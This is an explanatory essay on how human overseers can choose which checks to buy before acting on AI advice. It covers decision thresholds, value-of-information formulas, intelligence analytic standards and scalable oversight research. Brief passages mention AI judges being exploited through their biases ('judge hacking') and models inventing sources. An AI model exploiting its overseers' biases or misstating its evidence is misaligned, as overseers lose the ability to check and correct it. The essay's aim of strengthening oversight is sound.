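# Deciding which extra evidence to demand before acting on AI advice

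## The decision an overseer faces after receiving AI advice

Deciding what to verify before acting on AI advice is a problem in decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain. It comes up whenever an AI system (the adviser) makes a judgment, such as that a scan shows no tumour or that a contract is valid, and another person or body (the overseer) is responsible for what happens next. The overseer can act on the advice, refuse it, or first pay for a check, which is any extra evidence, whatever its source. The hard part is knowing which check, if any, to buy.

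Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, describe two everyday versions of this decision. A clinician sees an algorithm's risk score and can then review more records or order tests before choosing a treatment. An office worker gets an answer from a generative assistant and can search for confirmation before submitting it. In both cases, getting more evidence takes time, effort or money. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of how people treat AI-generated content, lets its simulated users accept, verify or discard that content. Their choice depends on how much they trust the source, how much effort they have left and how much is at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stakes are 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for casual explanations. If the stakes are zero everywhere, the simulated users accept everything.

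Informative advice can do harm even when the person can always look further. Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the world has only two possible states, such as a part that is either sound or faulty, but it can happen with three. In their example, a patient may be at low risk, severely ill or unsuited to the treatment, and the advice can leave the clinician sure enough to skip a diagnostic step that would have improved the final decision. Their proof assumes a person who reasons perfectly about probabilities and knows exactly how reliable the adviser is, which is a lot to ask of a real overseer.

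### A software update at a hospital

In a fictional case, a hospital's systems manager must decide whether to install a software update or delay it. An AI has advised that the update is safe to install. Given that advice, there is a 6% chance that the update is faulty. Installing a faulty update would cost the hospital $1 million, and delaying a sound one would cost $100,000. Installing a sound update or delaying a faulty one would cost nothing.

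| Loss, in thousands of dollars | The update is sound | The update is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Install it | 0 | 1,000 |
| Delay it | 100 | 0 |

Before deciding, the manager can buy a review by a second AI model for 1 or a full test on a copy of the hospital's system for 15. All of these figures are invented.

Both kinds of loss have precedents. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned the internet addresses of US hospitals and found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 for which they had data (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). The opposite mistake came to light in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware locked English hospitals out of their own systems. The National Audit Office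 found that none of the affected organisations had applied a Microsoft patch that the health service's own technology body had advised them to install. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues cite this finding and value the lost activity at infected hospitals at £5.9 million (*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, 2019).

The dilemma has become more common because AI tools now find software flaws faster and vendors must issue more emergency patches. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times last year's figure, and experts blame the surge in patching for some recent outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also reports that IT teams are scrambling to fix the flaws AI uncovers and that some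 of the fixes bring systems down.

### Why "always verify" and "trust the best model" both fail

Two simple rules would let the manager avoid choosing which evidence to demand: verify everything, or find the most accurate AI available and do whatever it recommends. Software teams already disagree over a similar choice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck limiting the gains from AI, and another that wants humans accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, forbids human review of code in the instructions it gives its AI agents.

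Verifying everything is difficult partly because there are too few reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the human review that remained was increasingly approval without comment. A company can keep a rule that every change gets a review while the review itself becomes less thorough. However, the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. Perhaps the lost scrutiny had been worth little, or perhaps the company's automated review made up for it.

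Some checks work but cost too much. Having a second radiologist read the same image improves accuracy but doubles the cost of the diagnosis. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) gives this as the reason US medicine has not widely adopted the practice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying the result, so for some tasks verification is technically possible but not worth the cost.

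Checks also make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who must decide whether to accept an argument she could not have produced herself. Each additional check protects her against a false claim, but it also gives a true claim one more chance to fail. A hospital manager who installs updates only when a large number of imperfect checks all come back clean will delay many sound updates.

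*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated software agents that act on remembered facts, some of them out of date, and compared policies for checking those facts on 2,000 controlled cases. Agents that never checked took a harmful action 14.2% of the time, against 0.55% for agents that always checked. But when the researchers added a penalty for each check to the losses from bad decisions, always checking came out worst, with a total loss of 0.89 against 0.68 for never checking. A policy that checked only when the expected benefit exceeded the penalty scored 0.42. With a small enough penalty, always checking would do better than never checking.

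Their results in a second simulated environment, AppWorld, favor selective checking less strongly. Always checking cut harmful actions from about 19% to 6%, but it also cut the share of tasks that the agents completed from 35.5% to 11%. Under the selective policy, harmful actions were at about 8% and agents completed 28% of tasks, far more than when they always checked but fewer than when they never checked.

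An overseer who trusts the best model can still get wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on questions about Colombian law. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness.

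Newer models may do better, but an overseer could not decide from a higher score alone, because accuracy does not measure how much harm an error would do in the case at hand. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent should confirm the address before sending something valuable, but for routine printed documents, confirming it would be more trouble than a mistake. They also prove that when a mistake would be harmful enough and the check is imperfect, the right choice is to refuse without checking, since even a reassuring result would leave too much risk.

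### Terms for describing advice and checks

To compare checks, an overseer needs a few terms, most of them from probability. If an AI approves invoices for a company and 20 of every 1,000 it approves are fraudulent, the *base rate* of wrong approvals is 2%. The base rate is how common an error is before anyone has looked at the particular case. For the hospital's manager, the base rate is the 6%, which already takes into account that the adviser judged the update safe.

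Now the company runs a check on the approved invoices. If the check flags 16 of the 20 fraudulent ones, its *detection rate*, the share of wrong advice that it flags, is 80%. (Doctors call this sensitivity.) If it also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones, its *false-alarm rate*, the share of right advice that it flags, is 5%.

*Updating* a probability means revising it in light of evidence. Here a flag raises the chance that an invoice is fraudulent from 2% to about 25%, because 16 of the 65 flagged invoices are fraudulent. The chance is this low, even though the check catches four frauds in five, because there are so many honest invoices that the 5% that are wrongly flagged outnumber all the frauds. If the check doesn't flag an invoice, the chance that it is fraudulent drops to about 0.4%.

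*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated adviser gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 of them are right. Models are often poorly calibrated. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model's raw confidence was off by about 32 percentage points on average, and a correction fitted to past cases reduced the gap to about 8. A manager whose AI reports 94% confidence should therefore not conclude that the chance of a fault is 6%, unless the AI's record on similar updates supports that figure.

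*Scalable oversight* is a term from AI research for methods by which a weaker judge supervises a more capable AI. For example, a manager who cannot read code may have to decide whether an AI's code is safe to run.

### The kinds of check

An overseer who wants more evidence has roughly eight places to get it.

- Asking the same AI again, in a fresh session or in different words, shows whether the answer is stable.
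- An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, instead of its text.
- A second model can review the first one's answer, or work on the question without seeing it.
- In a debate two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, while in the related procedure of consultancy a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it.
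- Source checking means opening the documents that the AI cites, to see whether they exist and support the claim.
- With a test, the overseer tries the advice out where failure is cheap, for instance on a copy of the hospital's system.
- New data are observations that were not available to the AI, such as word from another hospital that installed the update last night.
- A human expert can look at the case, with or without seeing the AI's answer first.

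These kinds of evidence differ in which errors they miss, as well as in price. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of many models and found them more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a strong second model may well accept the error it was supposed to catch. Source checking would be worthwhile for a lawyer in Bogotá, because Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal norms that models cited were correct, and that the rest were the wrong norm or did not exist. It would help the hospital's manager less, because she needs to know how the update behaves on her own machines.

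The thoroughness of the check also matters. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking one of its requirements at random. If the schedule has 50 requirements and violates only one, that check has a detection rate of 2%.

### Where the methods come from

The methods for choosing among these checks come from three fields that developed largely separately. The oldest is decision analysis. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* showed how to calculate the value of information before acquiring it. Wang and colleagues credit Howard with the principle that a check has no value if it cannot change the decision, however much uncertainty it removes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as how much it could reduce expected loss if the person used it optimally.

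Intelligence agencies were interested in the same question during the Cold War. In *A Value for Information*, which the CIA released in 1996, Oldham asks whether it was more valuable for the United States to know the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or missile interceptors, and proposes a way to measure the difference in value.

Formal rules for the quality of intelligence judgments came later. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the standard of analysts' work. The US intelligence agencies adopted common analytic standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023. The directive that contains them, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires agencies, among other things, to identify the critical gaps in their information. An official reading an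 intelligence report is in much the same position as an overseer with AI advice, since both have to act on a judgment they did not see being made.

The youngest field is scalable oversight. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) traces it to a paper from 2016 and three from 2018. The 2018 proposals included debate, from Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, and iterated amplification, from Paul Christiano and colleagues, which builds up the answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones. These proposals have to account for a fallible judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that people lean on prior beliefs and biases that an advanced AI may learn to exploit, a failure researchers call judge hacking. Zhang and colleagues also point out that much of this work aims to produce good training signals for AI models.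 The overseer's problem comes later, when the model is in use and someone has to accept or reject a single answer.

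## Finding the gaps in the advice with intelligence analysis standards

Before choosing a check, an overseer needs to know where the advice is weak. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which contains the ODNI's common analytic standards, sets out what US intelligence analysts must tell their readers about the basis of a judgment. Agencies grade their own reports against it. An overseer can use the same standards to question an AI, then use the answers to make a short list of doubts that could change her decision.

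In a fictional case, a company that makes electric motors buys all its magnets from one foreign supplier, whose export licence expires on March 31. If the supplier's government does not renew the licence on time, the company's production will stop, at a cost of $2 million. Buying a six-month stock of magnets now would prevent that loss but cost $250,000 in storage and borrowing.

In mid-February the purchasing manager asks an AI whether to buy the stock, and the AI advises against it. The AI writes that the trade ministry is likely to renew the licence on time, and states high confidence in this judgment. Three trade publications report that shipments are running normally, the supplier expects no problems, and the ministry has renewed the licence in each of the past four years.

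### Seven questions for one piece of advice

Seven parts of the directive help find what is missing from an answer like this. The questions and checks in the table adapt them to an AI adviser.

| Part of the directive | Question for the AI | Check it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Source quality | Where did each fact originate, how old is it, and could its source have a reason to mislead? | Open the original documents |
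| Likelihood, kept apart from confidence | What is the probability as a number? Separately, how much evidence supports it? | Compare the number with the AI's record on similar forecasts |
| Information, kept apart from assumptions | Which of your statements are reported facts, which are assumptions and which are conclusions? | Give a second model only the facts |
| Linchpin assumptions | Which assumption, if false, would reverse your recommendation? | Ask an expert about that one point |
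| Alternative hypotheses | What else could happen, or could explain the same facts? | Ask a second model that has not seen the answer |
| Indicators | What would we see in the coming weeks if you were wrong? | Collect new data |
| Critical information gaps | Which missing fact matters most, and who has it? | Ask whoever has it |

The directive tells analysts to judge source quality by factors such as a source's age, access, expertise, motives and possible deception. The purchasing manager opens the three trade publications and finds that they all quote the same press release, which the supplier issued in November. The three reports therefore count as one source, the supplier, which has a motive to reassure its customers so that they stay.

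Asking about likelihood costs nothing and can settle a decision. The directive ties seven verbal expressions to percentages, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). "Likely" means 55–80%, which leaves at least a 20% chance that the licence lapses. At 20%, going without the stock would cost the company $400,000 on average, more than the $250,000 price of the stock, so "likely" contradicts the AI's recommendation. When the manager asks for a number, the AI gives 90%, which is "very likely" on the directive's scale. The average loss then falls to $200,000 and the advice makes sense, provided that the 90% is well calibrated.

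The directive defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. The ministry's four past renewals of the licence are information, and the AI's prediction that it will renew again is a judgment. To make that prediction, the AI had to assume, without saying so, that the ministry still decides the way it did before. The directive requires analysts to state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills a key gap in the information, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. The government tightened its rules on magnet exports in December. If the new rules cover this supplier, the four renewals under the old rules are weak evidence that the ministry will grant a fifth. A trade lawyer in the supplier's country could probably check in an hour whether they do, which is much less work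 than reviewing the whole forecast.

The directive calls for alternative hypotheses especially when a judgment is very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have a large impact. The AI had considered only renewal and refusal. It had missed the possibility that the ministry would renew the licence a few months late, which would also stop production. Language models can supply alternatives quickly, but many will be convincing and wrong, and a manager who receives fifteen plausible alternatives may be worse off than one who receives three. For each alternative, it helps to ask what evidence would distinguish it from the AI's answer.

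The last two questions lead to the easiest checks in this case. The AI suggests looking at other exporters whose licences expired earlier in the year as an indicator. It says the most important missing fact is whether the supplier has applied for renewal, which the manager can check by asking the supplier for a copy of the receipt.

### What "high confidence" means

The AI said with high confidence that renewal was likely. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Likelihood refers to the event, while confidence refers to the basis for the judgment and can rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. However, the directive gives percentages for likelihood but no scale for confidence, so two analysts can both write "high confidence"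 and mean different things.

One can also argue that confidence levels add nothing, because a probability should already reflect how good the evidence is. Someone with poor evidence should stay close to the base rate. On this view, an analyst who reports a 90% chance with low confidence has either chosen the wrong number or added no information by stating the confidence level.

The case for keeping them is that equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one AI puts the chance of renewal at 90% after reading the ministry's decisions on 200 licences, and another puts it at 90% after reading a press release. If the company had to decide today, it should treat the two answers alike. But further news should move the second estimate much more than the first, so a check on the second is more likely to change the decision. Confidence is therefore useful for choosing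 checks, as long as the question is specific. "How far could your estimate move by the end of the month, and what would move it?" will get a more useful answer than "How confident are you?"

### Diagnosticity and the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The manager follows up on the indicator and learns that a competing exporter's licence expired on January 10 and that the ministry has still not decided whether to renew it. How much this should worry her depends on the evidence's diagnosticity, which is how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another.

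Suppose a delay like this occurs in 60% of cases where the supplier's own licence later lapses and in 10% of cases where it does not, making the delay six times as likely when the licence is going to lapse. Out of 1,000 such situations, the AI's original estimate implies 100 lapses and 900 renewals on time. The manager would see the delay in 60 of the 100 lapses and 90 of the 900 renewals, so the licence lapses in 60 of the 150 cases with a delay, or 40%. Learning of the delay has raised the chance of a lapse from 10% to 40%, and buying the stock is now clearly the better choice.

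The reports of normal shipments have no such effect, because the current licence is valid until the end of March and shipments would run normally in February whatever the ministry is planning. If the reports are equally likely under every hypothesis, the 10% stays at 10%, even after ten more of them.

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for finding out which evidence helps to distinguish between hypotheses. Richards Heuer, who helped to develop US intelligence analysis methods, introduced it to make analysts compare several explanations instead of collecting support for a favourite. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes the steps. The analyst lists the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, then rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). She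 removes evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart. Then she adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis, and the one with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely. Finally, she tests whether the conclusion would survive a different reading of a few critical items, and lists indicators to watch for.

| Evidence | Renewed on time | Renewed late | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
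| Shipments are running normally | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The supplier expects no problems | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The ministry renewed the licence four years in a row | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| A competitor is still waiting for a decision | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Each of the first two rows has the same rating in every column, so the manager can delete them without affecting the result. This removes most of the evidence in the AI's advice. Even an overseer who uses only this step of the method can avoid requesting checks whose result would look the same whether the advice was right or wrong.

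The bottom row is less trustworthy. It ranks renewal on time as the least likely outcome, although the earlier calculation still gave it a 60% chance. The sum leaves out the base rate and all the evidence in a hypothesis's favour. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, a hypothesis that four items strongly support and one strongly contradicts ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support, because the single item against the second hypothesis is milder.

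### Experiments on whether the method works

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 UK intelligence analysts, randomly assigned to two groups of 25. One group had just taken a course in ACH and had to use it. The other group could work however they liked and took the course afterwards. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to in a fictional region. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which of the traits the man had. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities from these figures by assuming that the traits were independent of one another, which gave the most likely tribe a 46% chance.

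The analysts who used ACH were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others and 33 for random guesses. With so few people, the difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.14), but the results show no sign that ACH improved accuracy. Both groups also gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without.

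Yet the same analysts were much better at recognising which evidence mattered. The researchers asked everyone to rate how useful each trait was for identifying the tribe, then compared the ratings with a calculated measure of usefulness. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the other.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work from this experiment. In the ACH group, 20 of 25 took some account of how diagnostic the evidence was, against 8 of 25 in the other group. But only 3 in the ACH group used the base rates, against 13 in the other. Considering diagnosticity more often did not lead the ACH group to better conclusions, as 36% of them picked the right tribe, compared with 33% of the others.

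This is still encouraging for an overseer, because she mainly needs to know which evidence to ask for, and ACH seemed to help with that. She can work out the probability separately, starting from the base rate. However, these analysts were rating evidence they already had, with the relevant percentages printed in front of them. An overseer has the harder task of judging how useful evidence such as a lawyer's opinion will be before she asks for it.

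The experiment also shows why "consistent" is too crude a rating. In the fictional region, 75% of one tribe and 25% of another spoke a language called Zebin, so a man's speaking Zebin is three times as likely if he belongs to the first tribe as if he belongs to the second. An analyst might still mark this evidence as consistent with both hypotheses and delete it, because he could belong to either tribe. Evidence is worthless only when it is equally likely under every hypothesis, so the manager should ask the AI roughly how probable the evidence is under each one, instead of whether it "fits".

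Some defenders of ACH say that its purpose is to put hypotheses in the right order, so errors in the exact probabilities do not matter much. Mandel and colleagues found that both groups' rankings were about equally poor. Defenders also say that the task was artificial. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, acknowledge that earlier tests had treated the evidence as perfectly accurate, which is rarely true of intelligence. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That doesn't seem quite right, because a matrix might well help someone with 200 reports more than someone with 12 traits on a page. The US government's 2009 handbook recommends ACH for large amounts of data but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cites no evidence for its recommendation.

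A defender of ACH could also say that the experiment did not really test the method, because most of the trained analysts did not follow it. Only 5 of the 25 added up the inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires, and 19 counted the evidence on both sides. Since the rule they ignored is the least defensible part of the method, following it might have made their answers worse. Heuer also suggested that ACH helps groups understand their disagreements, but Dhami and colleagues found little research on this. In the one study they discuss, bias persisted in every group, but the study had no group without ACH for comparison.

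Simple arithmetic helped the analysts more than the method did. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 23 percentage points to 15. For example, if someone gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so five points come off each. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the error down to 9 points. An overseer can easily check an AI's probabilities too, by asking for the probability of each hypothesis separately and seeing whether they add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong.

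### Rules for citing AI, and tests of AI against the standards

ODNI has also written rules for AI as a source of intelligence. In December 2024 it signed a revised standard, ICS 206-01, for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the standard replaced an unpublished version from 2017 and covers material from generative AI. According to Pangea Research, which writes guides for open-source investigators, the older version did not mention AI. The new one treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader must be able to judge. Pangea Research likens an AI's training data, accuracy rate and known failures to the access, reliability and limitations an analyst would describe for a human source. The model's version and the prompt matter too, since changing either can change the answer. The software vendor Babel Street reproduces a sample entry that names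 a generative platform and gives the full prompt.

The standard also covers data from a provider that is not the original source. The citation should include who created the data, where to find the original and what anyone has changed since. If a source changes quickly and helped shape the conclusions, the agency must keep a copy for at least a year.

These records let somebody else repeat the question, but they can't show that the answer is true. For the motor company, they would mainly prevent double counting. If the manager files the AI's answer as "AI summary of a supplier's press release", nobody will later mistake it for independent confirmation of what the supplier announced.

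To test how well language models meet Directive 203 without any prompting, John Borek and Seth Marcotte graded Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's own rating scale and compared them with human analysts. According to the summary in the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality of their sources, to express uncertainty and to separate facts from assumptions and judgments. They scored best on alternatives, relevance and clear argument. This makes an overseer's job harder, because the answer reads well but is poorest in the parts that would reveal its weaknesses. A high grade for alternatives also doesn't guarantee that the model considered the right ones. The motor company's manager should probably ask the questions about sources, likelihood and assumptions first.

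*CyberThreat-Eval*, a test built on the real workflow of analysts who study cyberattacks, found a similar pattern. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, describes its three stages. The models first judged the relevance of 488 articles, then searched for further information, and finally wrote a report with a confidence level for its conclusions. They did adequately at the first stage and got worse at each later one. None of them wrote a report on who was behind a complex attack that analysts would accept. Some of the models were of GPT-4's generation and are now far behind the best, so the scores are out of date. The order of difficulty may still hold, since sorting articles requires much less judgment under uncertainty than writing the report.

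There is still no settled way to verify that a model meets the directive. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists this as an open research question from an Air Force intelligence unit. The unit notes that the same input can produce different outputs and that a model may invent its sources. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) recommends amending the standards to account for AI tools.

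### Asking the AI what would change its answer

Most of the seven questions, in effect, ask the AI what evidence would change its advice. Models do not reliably provide this information unprompted. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice its author hoped to see in four situations. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team reports worrying behaviour in its latest model. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind. The author wanted the models to point out that the rumours might be wrong, suggest gathering more information and ask under what circumstances the company would actually pause. Instead, they mostly gave long strategic analyses and advice on what to do.

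The same thing happened when an executive asked how to divide computing power among several teams. The models' answers covered the teams' plans in detail but rarely addressed whether the decision needed a better process. These findings come from a couple of days' work by one person, who compared the models' answers with their own idea of a good one and called the conclusions very tentative. Still, the findings fit the weaknesses that Borek and Marcotte found. An overseer who wants to know what is missing should ask directly, since doing so takes almost no effort.

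The purchasing manager should still test the reply, because a model can name evidence that sounds decisive but has little effect on its answer. She can open a fresh session and ask the original question again, adding that a competitor has been waiting for a decision since January 10. If the AI had named such a delay as the thing most likely to change its view, but still gives a 90% chance of renewal on time, it was wrong about what would change its answer. She can also add a fact that ought to make no difference, such as a fourth report of normal shipments. If the estimate rises, the AI is treating worthless evidence as support. How often current models would pass these two tests is an open question.

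### What the standards leave out

The manager now has three doubts. The new export rules may cover this supplier, the supplier may not have applied for renewal, and the competitor's long wait may have nothing to do with magnets. The directive helped her find these gaps. It includes an instruction for analysts to address the critical ones, but no method for deciding how much to spend on each gap or whether to leave it open.

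Even an important gap is not worth filling if the answer would not change the decision. After the news about the competitor, the chance of a lapse is 40% and the company should buy the stock. Suppose that a receipt for the supplier's application would bring the chance down to 20%. The manager would be much less worried about a lapse, but she would still buy the stock, because going without it would cost $400,000 on average and buying it costs $250,000. The receipt would therefore be worth nothing for this decision, even if it took only a phone call to get. The lawyer's opinion might be worth thousands of dollars if it could show that the new rules do not apply, because the company could then save the $250,000. To compare the two, the manager needs to estimate how likely each result is and what she would do after seeing it.

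## Calculating what one extra check is worth

A check is worth running if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. An overseer needs six numbers to work this out. The table gives them for the hospital's software update, where the check is a full test on a copy of the hospital's system. The whole case is fictional, including the test's two error rates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Software update |
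|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the advice is wrong | 6% |
| L | Loss from acting on wrong advice | $1,000,000 |
| D | Loss from refusing right advice | $100,000 |
| s | Detection rate of the check | 95% |
| f | False-alarm rate of the check | 2% |
| c | Cost of the check | $15,000 |

### The action threshold

Suppose for now that the manager has no test available. If she installs the update, she loses L whenever it is faulty, for an average loss of qL, which is 6% of $1 million, or $60,000. If she delays, she loses D whenever the update is sound, for an average loss of (1 − q)D, or $94,000. She should install it because the average loss is smaller.

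The higher the chance of a fault, the worse installing looks and the better delaying looks. They are equally good when qL = (1 − q)D, and solving for q gives the action threshold:

q = D / (L + D)

The hospital's threshold is 100,000 / 1,100,000, or 9.1%. The manager should install if the probability that the advice is wrong is below this threshold, and delay if it is above. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, so it is 1 in 11 whenever the loss from acting on wrong advice is ten times the loss from refusing right advice.

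Medicine has the same formula, with disease in place of wrong advice and treating in place of refusing. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, puts the threshold for treating a patient at C / (C + B), where C is the cost of treating someone who does not have the disease and B is the benefit of treating someone who does. For a safe and effective treatment, such as antibiotics for pneumonia, the threshold may be under 10%, so a doctor can be right to prescribe antibiotics to a patient who probably doesn't have pneumonia.

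Both losses have to be measured in the same unit, which is hard when one is money and the other is suffering. The primer describes a man with chronic pancreatitis whose surgeons were reluctant to operate because 5% of such patients die in surgery. He said living 20 years with his pain was worth the same to him as living 12 years without it. His doctors could then weigh the chance of relief against the risk of death. The comparison favored surgery, and the surgeons scheduled it.

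### The value of perfect information and the value of a real test

If the manager could learn for certain whether the update was faulty, she would install it if it was sound, delay it if it was faulty, and lose nothing. Without that knowledge, she installs it and loses $60,000 on average, so perfect information is worth $60,000 to her. In general, the value of perfect information is the smaller of qL and (1 − q)D.

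This limits what she should spend. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a paper in decision analysis, uses the term "buying price" for the most one should pay to resolve an uncertainty, and notes that no other way of investigating that uncertainty can be worth more. If a consultant offers to examine the update for $70,000, the manager can decline without asking how good the consultant is.

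A real test makes mistakes. Suppose the AI has called 10,000 updates like this one safe, of which 600 are faulty and 9,400 are sound. The test flags 570 of the faulty updates, misses the other 30, and wrongly flags 188 of the sound ones. If the manager delays every flagged update and installs the rest, she avoids 570 losses of $1 million each but causes 188 needless delays that cost $100,000 each. This saves $551.2 million, or about $55,100 per update, which is the value of the test. Subtracting the test's $15,000 cost leaves a net value of about $40,100 per update.

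As a formula, for an overseer who would otherwise act on the advice:

value of a check = qsL − (1 − q)fD

The first term is the loss the check prevents, and the second is the loss from its false alarms. If the second term is larger, the overseer does better to ignore the flags, so the check's value is zero rather than negative.

An overseer who would otherwise refuse gains from a check in a different way, because it can clear advice that she would have wrongly turned down. She saves D each time the check clears right advice and loses L each time it clears wrong advice:

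value of a check = (1 − q)(1 − f)D − q(1 − s)L

If the result is negative, the value is again zero. Suppose the AI had a much worse record and the chance of a fault were 30%. The manager would delay without the test, but with it she could install most of the sound updates. On average, this would save $68,600, while the faulty updates that passed the test would cost $15,000. The test would therefore be worth $53,600, almost as much as before.

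The same formulas apply to the $1,000 review by a second AI model, but its detection rate is harder to estimate because both models may miss the same faults.

### The testing zone

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease that determine when a doctor should order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth its cost and risk only between the two thresholds.

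An overseer can find both limits by setting the value of the check equal to its cost. The formula for someone who would otherwise act gives the lower limit, and the formula for someone who would otherwise refuse gives the upper one:

lower limit = (c + fD) / (sL + fD)

upper limit = ((1 − f)D − c) / ((1 − f)D + (1 − s)L)

For the full test, the lower limit is 17 / 952, or about 1.8%, and the upper limit is 83 / 148, or about 56%. If the chance of a fault is below 1.8%, the manager should install the update untested. If the chance is above 56%, she should delay the update without paying for the test.

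| Chance of a fault | Best action without the test | Value of perfect information | Value of the test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Install | 10 | 7.5 | −7.5 |
| 6% | Install | 60 | 55.1 | 40.1 |
| 9.1% | Either | 90.9 | 84.5 | 69.5 |
| 30% | Delay | 70 | 53.6 | 38.6 |
| 60% | Delay | 40 | 9.2 | −5.8 |

(Amounts are in thousands of dollars.)

The test is worth most at the action threshold of 9.1%, where the manager has no reason to prefer either action. At 50%, she is least sure whether the update is faulty, but the test is worth only $24,000 because she already knows she should delay.

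### Informative checks that are worth nothing

A check that cannot change the overseer's action, such as the receipt from the magnet supplier, is worth nothing for that decision, however much she learns from it.

The primer gives an example from cardiology. A patient whose chest pain has all the typical features of angina has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal result on an exercise test would raise this to 98%, and a normal result would lower it to 76%. The test is informative, but most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so they would treat the patient either way.

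A check with a high detection rate can still be worth nothing if neither result would change the decision. Suppose someone offers the hospital's manager an automatic scanner that flags 94% of faulty updates, nearly as many as the full test, but also flags 65% of sound ones. When the scanner flags an update, the chance of a fault rises from 6% to about 8.5%. When it doesn't, the chance falls to about 1%. Both are below the 9.1% threshold, so the manager would install the update either way, and the scanner is worth nothing to her.

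She can quickly check whether a flag could change her mind by dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate. The result has to exceed (1 − q)D / qL, which is the average loss from delaying divided by the average loss from installing. Here that threshold is 94,000 / 60,000, or 1.57. The full test's ratio of 47.5 is high enough, but the scanner's 1.45 is not.

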